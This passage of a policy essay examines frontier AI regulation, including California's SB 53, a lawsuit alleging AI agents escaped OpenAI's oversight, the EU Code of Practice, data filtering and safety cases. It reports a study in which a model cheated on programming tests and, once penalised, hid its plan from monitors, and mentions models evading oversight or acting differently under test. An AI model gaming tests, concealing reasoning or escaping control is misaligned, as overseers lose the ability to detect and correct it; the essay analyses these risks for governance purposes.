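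A statement doesn't break the ban if the company made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. For example, if a developer announced on the basis of careful tests that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, the exception would probably apply even if the tests later turned out to have a flaw. But if the developer's own scientists had warned that the tests were unreliable, an executive's sincere belief in them might not be enough.

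The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework and skips a required safeguard has still failed to comply with it. A court could consider the honest mistake when judging how severe the violation was.

Safety promises already had some force under older law, which California is now using. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, then served it with a subpoena. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI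 told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether the suit's allegations are true.

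A claim that a company deceived the public depends on what people would have understood from its statements. SB 53's duty to comply with a framework is simpler where the framework contains a relevant promise, because the state needs to show only what the company promised and what it did. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the law's author, calls this gap a mistake. A framework has to address the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use only where that risk is catastrophic, so a company could have poor controls against smaller break-ins without violating a promise about the largest ones.

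### Redactions

A developer's right to redact trade secrets and security details also applies to its framework. The developer must describe and justify any redactions as far as the need for secrecy allows.

Companies have good reasons to black out parts of their safety frameworks. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief, and the exact questions in a biological weapons test might help someone build a weapon. But the most sensitive detail is often the one readers need to check a promise. If a company promises to withhold any model that scores above a certain mark but blacks out the mark, readers can't tell whether it has kept the promise.

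Under the Act, the company must keep the full version but doesn't have to send it to the state. An official who suspects a breach has to ask for the full version, and getting it may take a while. In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas about the hack with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

### Evidence from factories and oil wells

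Management-based regulation is much older than AI law. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the standard account in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which draws on American rules on food safety, chemical accidents and toxic substances. They divide a firm's activity into three stages: planning, acting and producing results. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this works best when firms differ widely and regulators find their results hard to measure. If every factory used the same process, the government could specify the best equipment.

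Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement but fits the condition about variety less well, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and they use broadly similar methods. The better argument for flexibility is that those methods change quickly.

The best-known statistical test of the technique, Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), compared about 31,000 American manufacturing plants in states that did and didn't require them to write pollution-prevention plans. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others, but the effect faded after about six years. Massachusetts, one of the states with such a law, didn't require firms to carry out their plans. Planning probably helped because managers found waste they hadn't noticed, and cutting it saved money on materials such as solvent.

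That result may not carry over to AI. Some safety work pays for itself, since customers don't want a model that deletes their files. But delaying a release or refusing profitable requests costs money, and planning alone won't make developers want to do either. The factories also had to report their toxic releases to a public federal database, so researchers and neighbours could see whether a plan had worked, but no such database exists for catastrophic AI risk.

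Planning can turn into paperwork, as it did at large oil companies. American law required them to prepare response plans for large offshore spills, and federal officials had approved BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. The plan listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the local wildlife and gave contact details for an expert who had died several years earlier. At a congressional hearing that June, Representative Ed Markey pointed out that other large oil companies had almost identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses.

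The government approved the oil spill plans, whereas SB 53 doesn't require approval for a framework. But a spill plan could go unread for years because large spills were rare. A frontier developer has to use its framework every time it releases a model, and outsiders can compare the framework with what the company reports about that model. This makes it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it entirely, although the company can still write a weak one.

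### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company is liable for breaking promises it chose to make, so it can reduce its legal risk by making fewer of them. A developer that promises 200 hours of testing might be sued if it does 150, while a rival that promises "appropriate" testing and does 20 hours would have a much easier case to defend. SB 53 could therefore discourage the most careful companies from writing down their best practices.

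Companies also have reasons to be specific. A clear commitment can reassure customers, insurers and employees, and a very vague framework might not satisfy the duty to describe all ten subjects. How specific companies make their frameworks will depend partly on how strictly the Attorney General interprets that duty.

The most prominent promise a company has withdrawn is Anthropic's pledge to pause. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

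A serious argument for the change is that if the most cautious developer stops and its rivals carry on, the world may end up with equally powerful models from less careful companies. The counterargument is that the old pledge mattered most when it was hard to keep. A company in a close race is now allowed to continue just when it is most tempted to cut corners.

The change came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing doesn't show that the law caused it. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic had already announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the Act and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. On that account, California could never have enforced the pledge to pause.

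This arrangement lets any developer put modest commitments in the document that binds it and keep ambitious ones in another that it can abandon freely. However, a document's label may not settle whether it counts as a framework, because SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The Responsible Scaling Policy looks a lot like that, and the Attorney General could argue that it is part of Anthropic's framework whatever the company calls it.

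Even if he won, Anthropic could still have dropped the pledge, because SB 53 lets companies abandon a commitment as long as they publish and justify the change. Anthropic could easily have done both.

OpenAI still says it will slow or stop development or deployment when it can't sufficiently safeguard a system, "as required per our preparedness framework". SB 53 obliges OpenAI to comply with its framework, so such a requirement has legal force as long as it stays in the document. But the April 2025 version of the framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to several conditions, including a public acknowledgement. A company with this kind of exception in its framework can lower its safeguards without breaching or amending the document.

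### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken its own framework came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. This meant OpenAI was treating the model as capable enough to enable significant cyber harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

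The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required further safeguards against misalignment. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

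OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to OpenAI, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

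Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on stand-in tests.

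The disagreement is therefore about both wording and science. A judge could work out from the framework's text what it required. But whether the model had long-range autonomy is a scientific question, and even OpenAI had no firm answer to it. OpenAI might lose the argument about wording and still be unable to say whether its own reading would have protected anyone.

If the clarification in the safety report added a new condition rather than explaining what the framework had always meant, it may have been a material modification. OpenAI should have published any such modification in a revised framework with a justification. A company that can reinterpret its framework in each new model's report has little need to amend it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release, which is reasonable because OpenAI wrote the framework and knew which model it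 was about to launch.

Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 doesn't require them to read safety frameworks this way, but it does require them to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which might lead a judge to do so. If judges instead accept any plausible reading that a company offers, the company's safest choice is to write a vague framework.

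The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding appears to have followed, so the allegation remains unproven. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

### Grading the frameworks

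*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, backed by 21 more specific indicators. The criteria cover whether the measures would reduce risk if the company followed them, whether it is likely to follow them, and whether outsiders could tell. SB 53 mostly makes companies more likely to follow their frameworks, but a company could fully follow a framework that does nothing to reduce risk.

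The most detailed scores come from *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management. They graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on how safety-critical industries manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

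The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none of the companies put a number on how much risk they would tolerate or stated clearly which capabilities would make them pause development. Most also lacked a systematic way to look for unforeseen dangers. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so much of the weakness was avoidable.

The researchers took demanding criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn what can go wrong, so a lower score partly reflects how young the AI field is. They also graded only documents, and a company may do more than it writes down, especially if it is worried about liability, or it may do less. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so the scores best describe the industry shortly before SB 53 took effect.

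Vagueness lowers a framework's grade and also makes the framework harder to enforce. If a company doesn't say how much risk it will accept or when it will pause, it can't violate its framework on either point. A framework could address all ten of SB 53's subjects and still get a very low mark from Stelling and colleagues, so legal compliance is weak evidence that a framework is good.

Ziosi lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces as it implements the law. The Attorney General could insist on more than a few general sentences about each subject, but he can't easily demand a numerical risk limit that the Act never mentions. Legislators could add one. OpenAI opposed SB 53 originally, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state-written baseline standards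 that Newsom's office proposed in November could go further and set a minimum for every framework. A modest version might require each company to state its own risk limit and the conditions under which it would pause, but leave the choice of safeguards to its engineers.

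## Reducing risk during design, training and internal use

A developer can deal with some dangers after it finishes a model, for instance by blocking requests about pathogens. Others are much harder to fix that late, because nobody can recall stolen weights and it is difficult to make a model forget what it learned in pretraining. This is the main argument for legal duties that begin before a model's public release. The main argument against them is that training methods change every few months, and the companies understand those methods better than legislators do.

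### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* places four duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

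A provider's duty to assess and mitigate a model's risks applies to its development, including training, as well as to its sale and use.

It is less clear when the duties begin. According to a recital of the EU AI Act (explanatory text that helps courts interpret the articles), the duties apply once the model is on the market. But the law firm Freshfields reports that the European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from its first large pretraining run. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* dates the duties from the start of that run.

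These positions are compatible. If a company starts pretraining in January and launches the model in Europe in October, the duties would take effect at launch but also cover what the company had done since January. A company that assessed nothing until September couldn't go back and test the half-trained model. Any developer that expects to sell in Europe therefore has to act from the start as if the duties already applied.

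The European Commission's reading might not survive a legal challenge. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that ignores them takes a risk.

### The Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the safeguards, which Article 55 doesn't name. Companies can sign the code to demonstrate compliance. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

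Companies that sign must repeatedly identify and analyse each model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable and mitigate those that aren't.

Every signatory has to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; humans losing control of the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios describing how each one could cause harm.

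The company then analyses each risk. It gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model itself. It works out the steps by which the model could lead to harm, then estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or a label such as "moderate".

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above the one the model has reached. For example, a developer might start its next cyber tier at the point where a model can break into half of a set of well-defended test networks without help. The Code also requires a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's ability and users can get round safeguards. The developer might therefore act when the model breaks into 35 percent of the networks.

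If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce it to an acceptable level before it continues to develop, sell or use the model. This can mean stopping a training run, so the duty covers more than release. But the company defines its own risk tiers and decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable. The Code limits this discretion by requiring the company to have a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as going beyond best practice, and to give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy.

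Each requirement applies at a different point in the model's life.

| When | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before its EU release | Confirm its safety framework |
| At trigger points that the company chooses in advance | Run lighter tests |
| Throughout development and use | Apply safety mitigations |
| Until it publishes or securely deletes the weights | Protect them against theft |
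| Before EU release, and when the case for the model's safety weakens materially | Complete the full cycle |
| By EU release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Give the AI Office a report on the model |

The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It also covers test results, mitigations and their limitations, and plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company must keep detailed documentation for at least ten years after release.

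The Code requires "appropriate" safety mitigations and gives examples. Companies can filter training data, fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests, make its reasoning easier to inspect, monitor its inputs and outputs, or give only vetted users access at first. The list also includes techniques that would provide quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which nobody can yet offer for a frontier model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) credits the Code with turning the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards. The Code does this for the process, but less so for the mitigations, since a company can leave out any technique on the list if its other measures are good enough.

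*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, and at least 91 percent considered each of 27 measures technically feasible. They rated incident reporting and sharing security information as the most effective, with risk assessments and outside audits before release also near the top. These ratings are expert opinions, so they can't establish how much any measure reduces risk.

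### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required a developer, before training began, to secure its systems, write a safety and security protocol, and build the capability for a full shutdown. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and when it would shut the model down. It would also have needed to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it.

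A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, including modified versions. Fei-Fei Li argued in 2024 that a kill switch would make programmers reluctant to build on open models that might disappear. The final wording partly met this objection by excluding copies on other people's computers. That also meant a shutdown couldn't have stopped a stolen or downloaded model. The capability would have been most useful against an agent misbehaving on the developer's own servers. Even then, the developer would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

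SB 53 does not list separate duties that apply before training. A large developer must describe how it applies mitigations "based on the results of assessments", which suggests that some version of the model already exists. A company could probably satisfy the law by explaining that it trains its models on all the data it can find and adds safeguards afterwards. But the California Legislature defined catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's development and storage, so a framework that ignored theft or an escape during training would arguably be incomplete.

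SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan before they knew what the model could do, so much of the plan would have been guesswork. SB 53 avoids this problem, but it gives developers no legal reason to consider safeguards that they can use only at the start of development.

### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data is a good example of such a safeguard, because a developer that changes its mind later may have to retrain the model.

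In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether removing nearly all text about biological threats from a model's training data prevents it from learning about them. They used a list of specialist terms to flag documents that might be hazardous, then had a small AI classifier judge only the flagged documents in context. They trained several models from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

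The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to undo the protection by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times longer than models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining.

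Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute. The share should be smaller for a frontier model, because training a larger model takes more operations per token while the classifier's work per token stays the same. Lost knowledge is likely to be a bigger drawback than the added compute. A filter that removes papers on dangerous viruses may also remove some that a vaccine researcher needs.

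O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information it was given, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore reduces risk less for an agent with internet access than for a model working alone. It also works better for specialised facts than for general skills. A developer can remove papers about a particular virus, but removing everything that helps a model hack would also make it much worse at programming.

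These models were also small. By the usual formula, training one took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/4,400 of the American threshold. A frontier model might learn from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, or infer facts it never read. Anthropic reported a more modest result in August 2025. On questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its filtering reduced the model's margin above chance accuracy by a third, with little effect on useful abilities.

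Later work has addressed the problem of scale. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual words and word fragments from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents, and filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. This is encouraging, although their models were also far smaller than frontier models.

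*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues, describes an alternative to filtering training data. The method steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a separate set of weights, which the developer then deletes. When some documents were mislabelled, it removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than ordinary filtering did. If the method works on large models, a law that specifically required filtering might discourage developers from switching to a better method.

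Training data can also affect how a model tends to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 45 percent to 9 percent. The Code lists data that might give a model undesirable tendencies as something to filter.

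Legislators could turn these findings into a duty by requiring each developer to filter hazardous biological data or explain why another measure works at least as well. This would be safer than requiring a particular filter, which would probably be out of date within a couple of years. It would also be safer than setting a maximum score on a test of dangerous knowledge, because developers might then train models to do badly on that test. The duty would be most valuable for models with published weights, since their developers can't rely on monitoring users.

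### Checks and safety training

Once training is under way, a company tests the model at the Code's trigger points, which it can define by time, compute, stage of development or new powers such as internet access. For example, it might test after every doubling of compute and again before reinforcement learning begins. The tests can be quick and automated, but their results may require the company to investigate further or go through the full cycle.

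The developer then trains the model to behave safely, often by fine-tuning it to refuse dangerous requests. Under the Code, mitigations must withstand attempts to trick or retrain the model, and the developer must consider how it plans to release the model. Refusal training might be enough for a model available only through a monitored app, but not for one whose weights anyone can download and alter.

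Safety training can also hide a problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote out its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could spot it. The researchers then penalized the model during training for reasoning that revealed such plans. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

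A law that made developers train away every sign of bad intent could make their models harder to supervise. The European Commission's Code is more careful. It requires companies to report the limitations of their mitigations, for example if training makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. They must also tell the AI Office about material changes in the risk landscape, which may include a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

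### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. Most other safeguards therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

The Code requires each signatory to specify which attackers it is defending against. The list must include criminals or other non-state groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. This closely matches the third of five attacker levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The two higher levels cover operations by the most capable state hackers. Signatories must also defend against any other attackers they expect, and a leading laboratory should probably expect foreign intelligence services.

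For unreleased models, the Code lists protections in much more detail than it does for training. A company must:

- keep a secure register of every device and location where it stores the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit
- check at least every six months who has access to them
- run background checks on staff who could reach them
- run models inside sandboxes, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

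The last measure reflects an unusually broad definition of insider threats, which includes AI models as well as employees. A company can replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitution. A model is exempt if the weights of a more capable model are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

SB 53 contains no such list. Anthropic's compliance framework for the Act covers protection of model weights, but a company that accurately described weak security would also comply, though the description would alert potential thieves to the weakness.

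### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for about six months before the public did. The most consequential internal use may be building the next model. If AI systems do more of that work, mistakes or sabotage could carry over into later models before anyone outside the company has seen the first one.

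It is uncertain whether the EU AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Pistillo, of the research organisation Apollo Research, argues that it often does. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use". He would exclude models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company that also used its model to draft contracts or screen job applicants couldn't rely on that exception.

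There are also good arguments that the EU AI Act does not cover models used only internally. Its phrase about own use applies to AI systems, meaning complete products, while its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing them on the market. The Act also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. An American company could also argue that it uses the model only in California. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, the EU has a weak legal basis for regulating purely internal models.

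SB 53 explicitly covers catastrophic risk from internal use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who specifically need them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

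An earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed this requirement, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns. Publication could have revealed a company's product plans and helped thieves identify which unreleased model was worth stealing. But without it, independent researchers can't point out that an assessment missed an obvious danger. A developer that misled the office about catastrophic risk would still break SB 53's ban on false statements.

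Timing is another weakness. Suppose a company starts using a model on 5 January, assesses it on 1 February and sends its summary at the end of March. By then the model could have been writing the company's software for 12 weeks. SB 53 doesn't let the office forbid such use or order changes. It also sets no deadline for the assessment, so any earlier review depends on the company's own framework. SB 1047 would have required an assessment before a developer used a covered model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

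In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that California will need a further response if AI fully automates AI research. Quarterly summaries seem too infrequent for that situation, because a company might develop and replace several internal models between reports.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. An operator has to identify what could cause a major accident and explain to the regulator why its precautions are sufficient. The company therefore has to make the argument for safety itself, whereas a test report can leave readers to work out what the results mean.

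*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out four arguments an AI developer could make that its model is safe: the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it wouldn't try even though it could, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The argument from incapability is the easiest to test, but it fails as models improve. The argument that a model wouldn't try is much harder to support, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test.

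In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. This stage is a sensible choice because models often act as agents in reinforcement learning, running code and using tools, so they could do damage during training. They may also learn to get high scores in ways their developers didn't intend.

A company making a safety case for continuing a training run might show that the latest version of the model failed to escape from a copy of its sandbox, that monitors caught planted examples of misbehaviour, and that engineers could stop the run within minutes. The company would need evidence for each claim and would have to explain what happens if a safeguard fails. It would also have to state how much more capable the model could become before it needed a new case.

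The cost depends partly on how long the training run is delayed. If 20,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, leaving them idle costs nearly $1 million a day. A company could reduce this cost by preparing the argument in advance or giving the chips other work. A mandatory wait would still put a careful developer at a disadvantage against a rival the law doesn't cover.

A safety case is also only as good as the people who write and review it. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI company that wants to finish a training run has a similar incentive to look for reassuring evidence.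 A legal requirement would need a competent reviewer who could reject the safety case, and few people outside the companies know enough about frontier training to review one well.

The Code already comes close to requiring a safety case, because a company must justify in detail why its model's risks are acceptable. But the company sends this justification to the AI Office around the time of release. Requiring a safety case during reinforcement learning would make the company write down its argument while it could still change the training.

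### Rules or standards

A legislature can write a legal duty as a rule, such as a requirement to use 256-bit encryption, or as a standard, such as a requirement to take reasonable care. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains that rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, because someone has to decide what they mean in every case. Rules are therefore better when the same situation arises often, as speeding does. This reasoning favours standards for frontier AI, where a handful of companies train a few models a year.

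SB 1047 included a standard. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. One way to understand reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1947 that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose filtering a model's training data costs $5 million and would prevent a possible loss of $1 billion. A developer should filter the data if the probability of that loss is above 0.5 percent. But nobody can currently say whether it is 5 percent or 0.005 percent, so a developer couldn't be sure what the law required, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach.

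A standard can, however, demand more than an industry's usual practice. In 1928, two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tug companies supplied radios. Four years later, in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand's court held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could apply the same reasoning to a cheap safeguard that no AI company uses. But the tug owners learned what the law expected only after the barges had sunk, so this approach is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe.

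SB 53 sets neither technical rules nor a standard of care. In a statement of intent, the Legislature wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it didn't make due care a duty.

The choice can differ between stages of development. Encryption and access control are mature fields, so detailed rules about protecting weights should stay suitable for a fairly long time. Methods for making a model safe during training are much less settled, and Baker and colleagues' result shows how a plausible rule could backfire. The Code largely follows this division. It lists specific security measures that companies must either adopt or replace with an equivalent, but requires only "appropriate" mitigations in training.

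*From Principles to Rules* (Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision, then adding specific rules as regulators learn what works. This requires a regulator with enough expertise to judge whether a company's choices are adequate, and a routine for revising the rules. A statement from the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, suggests a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

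## Testing before release and the power to stop a release

A developer can still change or shelve a finished model before release, and the law can add a check at that point. The table lists possible checks from lightest to heaviest.

| Check | Who decides on release | On what evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | The developer | Its own tests | None |
| Let outside testers in | The developer | Its own tests and theirs | Days to months |
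| Submit the model to a government body | The developer, unless the body can also block | Government tests | Depends on the deadline, if there is one |
| Refuse release above a risk limit | The developer first, then a court or agency | Anything that shows the risk is too high | None for most models, open-ended for a blocked one |
| Require a licence | A government agency | Whatever the agency demands | Until the agency approves |

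### Transparency reports

SB 53 requires the lightest check, a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model a developer deploys. A smaller developer's report needs to include only basic facts unrelated to safety, such as the release date and intended uses, so the company could complete it without testing the model.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its safety framework
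- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

The California Legislature set no minimum amount of testing. The report can come out with the model, so outsiders have no time to object before release. The report is more useful afterwards, when the Attorney General or a journalist can compare it with how the model behaves.

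The duty depends on how SB 53 defines "deploy". A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing a model with a third party primarily to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. This exception is sensible because a company might otherwise avoid outside testers so that it wouldn't have to publish a report about an unfinished model.

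The word "primary" leaves some room for argument. Suppose a developer gives an early version to 50 software companies, which use it for their daily work and send back bug reports. The developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report yet if its main purpose is to collect the bug reports, but it should already have published one if its main purpose is to win customers.

### Outside and government testers

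The EU's Code of Practice goes further and normally requires a company that signs it to have independent outsiders evaluate a model before release. The company can skip this if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

Outside testers need time to find dangerous capabilities. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with its o3 model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. A law that required outside testing but set no minimum period could therefore achieve very little.

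In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models by agreement with developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI said in May 2026 that they would give it early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Developers sometimes supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. This lets officials see what a model could do for someone who got around its refusals.

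OpenAI's June blueprint for federal legislation includes a government evaluator that could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper adds that most of what the plan needs, including its definitions of thresholds, doesn't exist yet. A company under commercial pressure could release a model despite a bad result, though the evaluator could still put pressure on the company, particularly by publishing its findings.

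A Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make federal evaluation compulsory. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to give an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy detailed information about it, including the training data, architecture and weights. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. MIRI, which supports the bill, praises it in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* because it would inform the government about coming AI developments. The bill would also put copies of several companies' most valuable secrets in one place, an obvious target for spies.

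### New York's deleted ban

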